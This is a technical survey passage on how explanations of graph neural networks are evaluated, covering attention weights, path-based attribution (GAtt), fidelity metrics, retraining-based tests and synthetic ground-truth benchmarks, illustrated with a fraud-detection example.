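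In one of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the network. On news topics, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only slightly, from 0.964 with learned attention to 0.960 with equal weights. They concluded that attention can't be an explanation on a task that doesn't need it. On hospital notes of patients with and without diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

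They then trained eight networks from different random seeds to see how much attention varies without any adversary. Attention was stable on one sentiment task and fairly arbitrary for notes of patients without diabetes. They also gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.699 with its own and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a network trained to make the same predictions with different attention. On a similar anemia task, however, those adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

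Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments convincing, but they refuted the inference that attention weights explain nothing because other weights would also work. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), which discusses attention in graph models, still describes the matter as contested.

Jain and Wallace also tested simpler models that process each word separately before attention combines them. On film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.65 in these models, compared with 0.37 in the recurrent ones. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes the words together before attention is applied, so a weight on one position is a weight on a blend of many words. In a GAT, only the first layer resembles the simpler models, because later layers attend to nodes that already contain information from their neighbours.

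### GAtt: following the weights along each path

GNN researchers who used attention as an explanation usually averaged each edge's attention weights over all layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that averaging understates how well attention works as an explanation. Their method, GAtt, instead traces how information reaches the target node.

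For a network with L layers, they draw a tree with the target at the root. Below it are the target's neighbours and the target itself, then the neighbours of each of those, and so on for L levels. An edge can appear in the tree several times. For each appearance, GAtt multiplies the edge's weight in that layer by all the weights between it and the root. It then adds up the results:

GAtt(edge) = Σ over appearances (edge's weight × product of later weights on the path)

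The paper's example is the edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, in a two-layer GAT. Its attention weight is 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, so the average is 0.575. The edge appears twice in the computation tree. In the second layer, it leads straight to the root and contributes 0.25. In the first layer, it feeds into node 27's earlier state, which has a weight of 0.25 in node 27's next update, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The two contributions add up to 0.475.

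The gap is wider for distant edges. Suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 has a weight of 0.5 in both layers. Averaging gives it 0.5, nearly as much as the edge next to the target. But whatever reaches node 40 in the second layer cannot reach node 27, so only the first-layer weight counts, and GAtt gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Averaging gives an edge the same score whichever node's prediction it is supposed to explain.

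GAtt has no settings to tune and no random starting point, so it always gives the same scores for a given network. But it leaves out the size and direction of the messages. In practice, whether this omission matters depends on the network.

### Testing GAtt on different networks

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues picked 100 target nodes at random from each dataset. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the edge's score to zero before the softmax and reran the network. They chose this over deleting the edge because deletion might create an out-of-distribution input. They then compared each edge's GAtt value with the drop in the probability of the predicted label.

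They also recorded whether the label itself changed. For this they report the AUROC, the probability that an edge whose reduction flips the label has a higher score than an edge whose reduction doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for two-layer networks on Cora, a citation network, are:

| Network | Correlation with drop in confidence: GAtt | Correlation: plain averaging | AUROC for label flips: GAtt | AUROC: plain averaging |
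|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| GATv2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| SuperGAT, mixed score | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| SuperGAT, dot-product score | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

SuperGAT, another attention network, has two versions. One scores an edge by taking the dot product of the two nodes' lists of numbers (multiplying them entry by entry and summing), and the other combines that dot product with the GAT score.

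On GAT, following the paths makes a large difference on all seven datasets that Shin and colleagues tried, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.88 for two-layer networks. Both parts of the method help. Without the multiplication by later weights, the correlation falls to 0.77 on Cora, and from 0.85 to 0.42 on the larger citation network Pubmed with three layers.

On GATv2, the correlation falls to between 0.05 and 0.27 across the seven datasets. Yet on Cora, GAT classifies 82.0% of test nodes correctly and GATv2 82.9%. A bank could therefore replace GAT with GATv2 and keep the same display of marked edges with little change in accuracy, but the marks would be much less related to the model's confidence.

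Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to static attention. They argue that GAT's weights behave more predictably because GAT ranks neighbours the same way for every target. The SuperGAT results fit this account, since the dot product also lets the ranking depend on the target. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The messages in GATv2 might differ more from one another, which would make the weight alone a worse guide to the effect. Measuring the correlation again with the size of each message included would help to test this explanation. If static attention is the reason, the feature that makes GAT's weights track its confidence also prevents them from depending on the particular pair of nodes.

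The high AUROC on GATv2 is compatible with the low correlation. Few single edges can flip a label, and those that can are usually close to the target, where GAtt gives high values anyway. A score can be high for these few edges and still rank the rest badly. There is a similar gap even for GAT on Arxiv, the largest dataset, where the ordinary correlation is 0.78 but the rank correlation, which gives every edge equal influence, is only 0.26. GAtt is therefore better suited to finding the one or two edges that matter most than to ranking a long list.

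### Does the test favour attention?

The test changes attention and then checks whether attention predicts the result. This is largely legitimate, though it sounds circular, because an edge in these networks affects the prediction only through its weighted message, so removing its weight is the same as removing the edge. A tiny weight means that the edge has little influence in that layer. A model can also fail the test, and GATv2 nearly does.

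Setting the score to zero does not reliably reduce attention, though, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Three neighbours each get a weight of one third whether their scores are all 3 or all 0. Setting one score to zero lowers that neighbour's weight to 0.02 in the first case and leaves it at one third in the second. If the score was negative, setting it to zero increases the neighbour's weight. The strength of the intervention therefore varies between edges for reasons unrelated to their importance, and it may also vary between GAT and GATv2, which compute their scores differently. Cutting the edge and letting the softmax rescale the other weights would avoid this. It would also be less disruptive here than in the networks that add up messages, because the remaining weights still sum to 1.

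The comparison also lacks a control like Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal weights, since Shin and colleagues compare GAtt only with plain averaging and random scores. An edge usually matters more if it is close to the target or leads into a node with few neighbours. GAtt would reflect both patterns even if all the weights within each neighbourhood were equal. Running it with equal weights would show how much of the 0.85 comes from what the network learned and how much from the shape of the graph.

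The faithfulness experiment also doesn't include GNNExplainer or any other post-hoc method. Those appear only in a separate comparison on graphs with planted patterns, where GAtt does well. The faithfulness test reduces one edge at a time, so in the running example both A's weight of 0.497 and B's weight would look badly unfaithful.

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compares explanation methods, including attention and GNNExplainer, on GNNs that coordinate several agents. It reports that GNNExplainer gave the most faithful explanations of ordinary models. When training also penalized spread-out attention, so that each agent concentrated on fewer others, attention became the most faithful explanation. The result is useful to someone who can choose how to train the model, but it doesn't help explain a model already in service, because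 the penalty produces a different model.

### When small changes to the graph move the weights

Hu, Huang and colleagues (*Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, 2024) added edges and neighbours to a few randomly chosen nodes and found that attention weights changed considerably, often changing which neighbours ranked highest. Fraudsters can add transactions, so an explanation that changes whenever they do is of limited use.

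Their remedy, Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI), retrains the attention with four requirements:

- The k highest-weighted neighbours should largely match those of the original network.
- These k neighbours should stay the same when noise disturbs the weights.
- The predictions should stay close to the original ones.
- The predictions should also survive the noise.

Constraining only the ranking of the weights would not be enough. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 rank the neighbours in the same order as 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049, but the second set gives two of them almost no weight.

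On the Amazon-Photo dataset, the added edges and nodes cut an ordinary GAT's F1 score from 0.82 to 0.24. With FGAI, the score fell only from 0.87 to 0.86, and the attention weights also changed much less. FGAI clearly improves robustness, but it is harder to tell from these results whether its attention weights are more faithful. The ordinary GAT's predictions changed, so a faithful explanation of them should change too, and it would be more worrying if the attention weights had stayed the same.

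Hu and colleagues treat stability as an important part of faithfulness, but attention can be stable without being faithful. Layer normalization, a standard way to rescale a network's internal values, made the GAT's attention almost as stable as FGAI did, but it lowered F1 to 0.44 before any attack. FGAI's first requirement also rests on the assumption that the original network's top neighbours were a good explanation.

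A deletion experiment in the same work comes closer to testing that. Hu and colleagues removed between 0 and 50% of the edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest weights, and counted how many nodes the network still classified correctly. On the clean graph, removing high-weight edges caused more errors than removing low-weight edges for every network, so the weights carried information about the edges' importance. After the attack, removing low-weight edges from GAT and GATv2 increased the number of correct predictions, so those edges had evidently been making the predictions worse. With FGAI, removing high-weight edges still caused more errors after the attack.

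The ordinary graph transformer in these experiments was much steadier than GAT. Its F1 on Amazon-Photo fell only from 0.85 to 0.81.

### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node attend to every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, asked whether the node pairs with high attention match the edges of the input graph. They averaged the attention weights over heads and multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers, which gives the total attention over all routes from one node to another. They then kept the highest values as the edges of a new graph and compared it with the input graph.

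When attention was unrestricted, the overlap between the two graphs, measured by F1, was below 4% on all seven datasets. When the model had a built-in preference for nearby nodes, it was between 28% and 86%. An analyst who highlights the pairs with the strongest attention in an unrestricted model will therefore mostly highlight accounts that never dealt with each other. The model may well compare those accounts, but a viewer could mistake a line between them for a payment.

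On graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes, the two designs reached similar accuracy, but their attention patterns were very different. In the unrestricted models, a few nodes received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues hypothesize that the model classifies each node by comparing it with these "reference nodes". Their models are small, with at most two layers and two heads.

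Some of El and colleagues' reference nodes might be attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their content. In language models, the first word of a text is often one. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) looked for sinks in ten-layer graph transformers trained on molecules. Sinks formed in models that score pairs by the dot product, but rarely in models built on GRIT, which uses a different scoring function. El and colleagues also used dot-product scores, but on different kinds of graphs, so only an intervention could settle whether their reference nodes are sinks. If the predictions depend on comparison with a reference node, changing that node's features should change the predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general case for such experiments, noting that researchers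 had been able to remove some heads with high average attention from language models with negligible effect.

Multiplying attention across layers is nevertheless common. *BiScale-GTR* (2026), a transformer for molecules, colours a molecule's fragments by importance using a version called attention rollout. Rollout averages the heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the part of each node's state that bypasses attention, rescales the rows to sum to 1 and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. A fragment's importance is its entry in the row for a special token that summarizes the molecule.

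Like GAtt, rollout accounts for dilution in later layers but not for the size or direction of the messages. Depth is also a problem, because each multiplication takes weighted averages of the rows, which tends to make them more alike. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) found that this contraction grows stronger with depth in trained transformers. In a deep enough network, the rollout for one node may look much like the rollout for any other. The paper therefore presents rollout as a description of how attention spreads through the layers, and explicitly not as an explanation of the model's predictions.

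## Scoring a graph explanation by removing parts of the input

The faithfulness test for GAtt weakened one edge at a time. Most tests of graph explanations remove a whole group of edges, either the ones the explanation marks or all the others, and record how much the output changes. These tests work for any method that marks edges, and they don't require knowing the correct explanation in advance. However, a change in the output is hard to interpret because the model has to process a graph with pieces missing.

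### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Let f(G) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full graph G, and let S be the explanatory subgraph. The two standard scores are

Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(S alone)

Fidelity+ is the drop when the tester removes the explanation. It estimates whether the explanation is necessary, so it should be high. Fidelity− is the drop when the tester keeps only the explanation. It estimates whether the explanation is sufficient, so it should be close to zero. Testers usually average both measures over many predictions.

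In the running example, T's fraud score is 0.9 with a link to A, B or both, and 0.1 otherwise:

| Explanation | Score without it | Fidelity+ | Score with nothing else | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The link to A passes the sufficiency test, although the model also responds to B. An analyst who sees only a Fidelity− of 0 might wrongly conclude that T would look innocent without its link to A. Fidelity+ would let the analyst catch this mistake, but it gives A the same score as C, which has no effect.

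Removing one edge at a time misses both A and B, so a tester would have to remove edges in pairs. For a typical account in the Indian bank data, with nearly 2,000 transactions, that would take nearly two million runs of the model.

Researchers often merge the two scores into one. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* subtracts Fidelity− from Fidelity+, which gives 0 for A, −0.8 for C, and 0.8 for A and B together. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and (1 − Fidelity−). With equal weights, A and B together get 0.89, but A alone and C alone both get 0. A, which is half of the right answer, therefore scores higher than C, which is wrong, only when the scores are subtracted.

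The last row of the table shows another weakness. Adding C to the explanation does not worsen its scores, and marking the whole graph gives the best possible scores. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares only explanations that leave the same share of the graph's edges unmarked. In *BAGEL*, a benchmark of nine explainers, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) average scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each explanation, report its size separately, and find that no explainer is clearly best.

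Some versions of the scores count correct answers instead of using probabilities, which penalizes faithful explanations of mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly flags an account, and removing the explanation from the input corrects the error. The model scores 0 before the removal and 1 after it, so the account contributes 0 − 1 = −1 to Fidelity+. This is the worst possible value, even though the explanation contains what caused the mistake.

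### Two ways to remove an edge

SubgraphX's high fidelity scores came from blanking the features of the marked nodes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* objects that this differs from removing edges, because the blanked nodes could still pass messages.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, study a related ambiguity in how edges are removed. A tester can delete an edge, and the network then recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as the number of neighbours and the attention weights. The tester can also keep the edge and set its message to zero. Suppose a layer averages T's incoming messages, and A and B send 1 while C sends 0. Deleting the edge from A leaves two messages, which average 0.5. Setting A's message to zero leaves three, which average 0.33. In a network that adds up its messages, such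 as a GIN, both operations give 1.

Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges with Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually raises the strength of all edges from zero to full and adds up the derivatives along the way. They built one ranking by treating a weakened edge as partly deleted and another by treating it as partly silenced, and scored each ranking under both kinds of removal. With GINs, the kind of removal made no difference, as they had proved. With GCNs and GATv2, each ranking scored higher under its own kind of removal in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and model. GNNExplainer's rankings also scored differently under the two kinds of removal in 7 of the 11 combinations.

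A comparison of explainers can therefore favour the one that shares the tester's definition of removal. The right definition depends on what the investigator wants to know. Deleting the edge shows how the model would score T if A had never dealt with it, while silencing A's message shows what that message contributed.

### When the cut-up graph is unlike the training data

A graph with parts removed, like one with the fractional edges in GNNExplainer's masks, may be unlike anything in the training data. Because of this out-of-distribution problem, the model's output may change even if the missing edges didn't matter.

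Suppose every account in the training data had at least two links, and the model happens to output 0.4 for any account with only one. Keeping only the link to A then gives a Fidelity− of 0.5 instead of 0. This score measures how the model treats accounts with a single link, but it makes the explanation look insufficient.

In MUTAG, the dataset of mutagenic molecules, an explanation that marks the NO₂ group has two edges, far fewer than the molecules the model was trained on (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*). Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found that explanations cut out of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules in a GIN's internal representations. The GIN classified these explanations as non-toxic, although they were valid toxic fragments.

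Amara and colleagues also scored artificial explainers whose quality they knew. On BA-2Motifs, a set of random graphs that each contain one of two planted shapes, random explanations got the best sufficiency score. On MNISTbin, graphs made from images of handwritten digits, an explainer that marked exactly the wrong edges scored best. Strange inputs may not be the only cause of the MNISTbin result. The correct explanation covers about 24% of a graph, so keeping the wrong edges retains the other 76%, which naturally preserves more predictions.

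The problem can be worse for Fidelity+. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that Fidelity+ runs the model on what remains after removing the explanation, and such remainders never appear in training. Slightly adapting the classifier eased the problem, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused the bad scores more than poor explanations did.

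*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats the shift away from the training data as a confounder, a hidden factor that distorts the subgraph's apparent effect on the prediction. Since the shift is hard to measure, the paper estimates the subgraph's effect with front-door adjustment, a causal inference technique that uses an intermediate variable. Most other remedies either remove less of the graph or train the model to handle missing parts.

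### Robust fidelity: removing less

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, robust fidelity, keeps the altered graphs close to the originals. To test whether the explanation is necessary, it removes each marked edge with a set probability (10% in their experiments). To test whether the explanation is sufficient, it keeps all the marked edges and removes each of the other edges with the same probability. It averages the drop over 50 random draws and leaves the model unchanged.

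To check whether this helps, they started from the planted answer and damaged it step by step, dropping some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones. A useful necessity score should fall as the damage grows, so its rank correlation with the damage should be −1:

| Dataset | GCN: Fidelity+ | GCN: robust version | GIN: Fidelity+ | GIN: robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
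| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Ordinary Fidelity+ is close to useless in four of the eight cases, while the robust version is nearly perfect in seven. With the GIN on Tree-Grid, where the researchers planted small grids in a tree, both versions rank the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalizes poorly on this task. Or the GIN may not rely on the planted grids, in which case a faithful score should differ from the planted answer.

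Removing less also causes a problem when several edges carry the same information. In the running example, the score drops only if A and B are removed together, which happens with 1% probability. The expected necessity score for the pair falls from 0.8 to 0.008. With 50 draws, there is a 60% chance that no draw removes both edges, in which case the correct explanation gets the same score as C.

### F-Fidelity: training a copy to expect gaps

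Robust fidelity assumes that the model stays accurate when small parts of its input are missing, but some models don't. In *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), an image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 56.7% when 5% of each image was missing and to 41.8% when 10% was missing. F-Fidelity therefore fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, usually up to 10%. It then computes robust fidelity on the copy, never removing more than that share. The fine-tuned copy of the image classifier was 73.1% accurate on intact images and 73.0% accurate with 10% missing.

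Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of noise to saliency maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images. Noisier maps should get lower necessity scores, so the ideal correlation between noise and score is again −1. Ordinary Fidelity+ had a correlation of +0.81, meaning that it generally gave noisier maps higher scores. Robust fidelity had +0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60, so only F-Fidelity had the correct sign, though it was still far from −1. On text, ordinary fidelity already worked well because the models were much less sensitive to missing words.

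These experiments cover images, time series and text, but not graphs. In the running example, A and B make up two thirds of T's links. Under the 10% limit, F-Fidelity would never remove both, so it could not show that they matter.

Because the masks are random, a single copy can be used to test any number of explainers. Comparing two explainers on one image dataset took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), an older method that retrains the model separately for each explainer.

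F-Fidelity can also help to choose an explanation's size. Zheng and colleagues proved, under idealized assumptions, that the necessity score rises as the explanation grows to include all the most important inputs and eventually falls as less important ones are added. On images of coloured digits, where they knew how many pixels belonged to the digit, the score's turning points gave a rough estimate of that number.

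### GInX-Eval: removing edges and training again

GInX-Eval adapts the ROAR idea to graphs. Amara and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run an explainer on every graph in the training and test sets and rank the edges of each graph by importance.
2. They remove the top 10% of edges from every graph.
3. They continue training the original network on the reduced training graphs and measure its error rate on the reduced test graphs. This error rate is the GInX score.
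4. They repeat the procedure for the top 20%, 30% and so on.

If the error rate rises quickly, the explainer found edges that carry information about the label. The network has had a chance to adapt to graphs with missing edges, so the errors are less likely to occur just because the graphs look unfamiliar.

A check on BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains either a planted house shape or a planted grid, supports this reasoning. Without further training, accuracy fell even when the researchers removed irrelevant edges first. With further training, removing irrelevant edges did not reduce accuracy, while removing the planted shapes reduced it sharply after the first 10%.

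Amara and colleagues ran this procedure on six datasets. MUTAG, BBBP and Benzene consist of molecules, MNISTbin comes from images of digits, and BA-HouseGrid and BA-2Motifs are synthetic. The researchers conclude that existing explainers are no better than random in most cases. Removing random edges did more damage than removing the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or Occlusion, which measures the effect of hiding parts of the input. GNNExplainer was among the better methods, roughly level with both random edges and the planted answers. The researchers contradict themselves on PGExplainer, first listing it among the methods that do worse than random and later saying it performs well.

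An explainer that only matches random edges might still be nearly correct, because on every dataset with known answers except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges depend on each other, so losing a few at random can spoil a whole pattern. A house with one wall missing, for example, may no longer count as a house. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion did worse than random, which is stronger evidence against them.

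The test also has little effect to measure on some datasets. On MNISTbin, the error rate rose by at most a few percentage points, however many edges the researchers removed. The network can probably recognize the digits from the node and edge features. On MUTAG, accuracy was still about 85% after the researchers removed a random half of the edges.

### Does retraining still test the original model?

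GInX-Eval changes the model before measuring anything, and this can reverse the verdict.

Suppose links to accounts like A and links to accounts like B are equally good signs of fraud, and every fraudulent account has both, but the model has learned to use only the links to A. The faithful explanation marks the link to A, and removing that link from the original model's input lowers T's score to 0.1. GInX-Eval removes such links from all the training graphs and continues training. The model can then learn to use the links to B instead, so its accuracy recovers and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. An explanation that marks both links gets a good score, although the original model ignored the links to B.

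GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information about the label the network could find only in the removed edges. Amara and colleagues mostly describe their results this way, as a measure of how informative the edges are. This measure is useful for checking whether a dataset's supposedly correct explanations matter, but it is weak evidence about which of several redundant signals a deployed model relies on.

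The pattern of removed pixels can also contain information about the class, and Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing this when they explain why they avoid ROAR. The same could happen in a graph. If an explainer marks a ring of edges in one class and a chain in the other, the retrained network might recognize the class from the shape of the removed edges. Accuracy would then stay high, making a good explanation look uninformative.

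F-Fidelity's random masks prevent this leak, but the tester still scores a copy of the model instead of the original. Training the copies with more of the input missing made them more robust, but they agreed with the original less often. Even with the usual 10% missing, the copy of one model for detecting machine faults scored 86.4% on intact inputs, compared with 82.2% for the original, so the copy had evidently learned something the original had not.

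One solution is to train the deployed model from the start on inputs with parts missing, so that the model being tested is the same one that is in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for text, and performance did not fall on any of its 16 datasets. A bank could similarly train a new fraud detector on accounts with some transactions missing.

### Are the scores interchangeable?

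Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the existing scores fit one template. Each score is defined by which changes it makes to the graph and how it measures the difference in the output. Fidelity− makes a single change, deleting everything outside the explanation. Robust fidelity makes many small random deletions. The Extension Sufficiency Test, designed for self-explainable GNNs, checks many graphs that contain the explanation.

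In principle, these choices matter a great deal. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation can get a perfect score under one set of changes and the worst possible score under another, if some graph containing the explanation gets a very different prediction. They warn that a bank could choose the test that makes its explanations look good and not disclose the settings.

They tested this by comparing three networks that select their own explanations (LECI, CIGA and GSAT) on a synthetic dataset. When they replaced the unmarked part of each graph with that of another graph, LECI had the highest sufficiency, with 81 out of 100 against 78 for GSAT. When they deleted random unmarked edges instead, GSAT led by 84 to 82. The order changed, but these differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, which was up to three points.

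Their criticism of necessity scores is easier to confirm. They prove that neither Fidelity+ nor its robust version depends on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains, which is why adding C made no difference in the table. Their alternative removes a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If that number is two, the pair A and B still scores 0.8. With C added, only one of the three pairs contains both important edges, so the average drop is 0.27.

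They tested this on GSAT by enlarging its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The robust version of Fidelity+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34. The tester still has to choose how many edges to remove, and Azzolin and colleagues recommend a fixed share of the average graph size in the dataset. If the tester removed only one edge in the running example, every explanation would score 0.

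### Must a perfectly faithful explanation be informative?

For some GNNs, the answer is no. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if changes outside it never affect the output and changes inside it always do. They then consider injective GNNs, which always give different neighbourhoods different internal representations, which helps them tell graphs apart.

In an injective GNN, every node and edge whose information can reach the prediction affects it at least slightly. A strictly faithful explanation must include all of them and needs nothing else. The explanation is therefore the node's entire computation graph when the prediction is about a node, and the whole graph when the prediction is about a graph. If the mule detector were injective, the strictly faithful explanation for an account would be everything within three hops of it.

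Such an explanation doesn't depend on what the network learned. Two injective networks with the same number of layers would have the same perfect explanation for an account, even if one flagged it because of a shared address and the other because of the timing of its payments.

The proof depends on the word "strictly", which makes a link that changes the fraud score by 0.0001 count just as much as one that changes it by 0.8. Azzolin and colleagues note that explanations can be more informative if testers accept ones that are faithful enough and smaller than the computation graph. If the link to C changed T's score by 0.01, for example, a tester who tolerated changes of up to 0.05 could accept an explanation that marks only A and B. A tester who tolerated only changes below 0.01 would reject it, so the result depends on the tolerance.

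## How the three kinds compare when the right answer is known

Removing parts of the input tests whether an explanation matches what the model uses, but it often means running the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on. Researchers can avoid this by building a dataset in which they know which part of the graph determines each label. They train a model on this dataset, run several explainers on the trained model, and check which ones mark that part, known as the ground-truth explanation. Attention weights, subgraph explainers and saliency maps can all be compared this way because each can give every edge a score. The comparison assumes that the model learned to use the part that determines the label.

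### Houses and infections

BA-Shapes is one of the synthetic graphs on which Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer. It consists of a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached at random. Each house has one node at the top of the roof, two in the middle and two at the base. The model classifies every node as top, middle, base or not part of a house. For a node in a house, the right answer for the explainer is the six edges of that house.

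Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) introduced a dataset called Infection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Its nodes are linked at random, and a small share are infected, which the model can read from the node features. The model has to predict how many hops each node is from the nearest infected one, with a single class for all nodes beyond its reach. The planted answer is the path from the nearest infected node to the target.

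The usual measure is again the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a value below 0.5 means the planted edges tend to rank lower than the rest. Suppose the planted answer in the running example is the links to A and B, and an explainer scores A at 0.9, C at 0.5 and B at 0.2. A correctly ranks above C but B ranks below it, so one of the two comparisons is right and the AUROC is 0.5.

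AUROC can be computed without choosing the explanation's size, but it can be high even when the highest-scoring edges are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 1,000 edges form the planted path, and 10 other edges score higher than all three. The AUROC is 0.99, yet a display of the 10 highest-scoring edges would show none of the path.

### Side by side on the same networks

Shin and colleagues trained three-layer GATs and GATv2s on both datasets and ran ten scoring methods on each network, including random scores. Two of the methods use attention weights: GAtt, which follows them along each path to the target, and plain averaging over the layers. On Infection they scored only nodes with a single shortest path to an infected node, so that there was one right answer. The AUROC values for eight of the methods are:

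| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
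| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ranking depends on the task and the network. Saliency beats GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer beats saliency on Infection with GAT, and the two are nearly equal on Infection with GATv2. FastDnX trains a simpler network to imitate the GNN and explains that network instead. It is the best method on BA-Shapes but close to chance on Infection with GATv2, so testing only on BA-Shapes would give a misleading picture of how well it works.

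Averaged attention scores 0.47 on Infection with GATv2, slightly below the chance level of 0.5. The difference is too small to mean that edges on the path get lower weights than other edges, but an analyst who marked the edges with the highest averages would learn nothing about the path. GAtt scores 0.86 with the same weights from the same network, so the problem is the averaging rather than attention itself.

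As in the faithfulness test, some of GAtt's advantage may come from the shape of the graph. Shin and colleagues note that on BA-Shapes, GAtt strongly favours edges close to the target, even within a house. The planted edges in both datasets lie near the target, so a score based on distance alone might also do well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The gradient methods also differ from each other. On BA-Shapes, saliency reaches 0.96, while Integrated Gradients gets 0.62 on one network and 0.52 on the other. This may be because they treat the sign of the derivative differently. Saliency takes the absolute value, so an edge that strongly lowers the probability of the predicted label still ranks high. Integrated Gradients keeps the sign and ranks such an edge last. AUROC counts every planted edge as correct whether it raises or lowers that probability, which would favour saliency if some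 edges of a house lower it. On Infection, the path is evidence for the label, and Integrated Gradients does better than saliency on GAT.

On Infection, every method in the table except PGExplainer and random scoring did worse on GATv2 than on GAT, even though GATv2 classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly and GAT only 92.7%. Either GATv2's computation is harder to trace, or GATv2 relies on something besides the planted path.

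A two-edge path from an infected node to the target shows that the target's distance from infection is at most two. To conclude that the distance is exactly two, the model must also check that none of the target's neighbours is infected. The links to healthy neighbours are therefore part of the evidence, but the planted answer counts them as wrong. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* avoids this problem with a version of Infection that puts distances of one and two in the same class, so any one such path is enough to identify the class. For nodes farther away, the planted answer is every path of up to two edges leading to the node, since the model has to check them all.

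### Earlier and later benchmarks

Averaged attention had also done poorly in an earlier study. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, compared it with several gradient methods on molecules and synthetic graphs, including BA-Shapes. For each combination of network, method and task, they trained 195 configurations and kept the most accurate 10%, all of which predicted more than 95% of the labels correctly. They suggested that a better way than simple averaging to turn attention weights into an attribution might help, and GAtt's results support that suggestion.

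Integrated Gradients and Class Activation Mapping (CAM) did best in their tests, which did not include GNNExplainer. CAM multiplies each node's final list of numbers by the output layer's weights for the predicted class, so it works only in networks that pool the nodes directly before the output.

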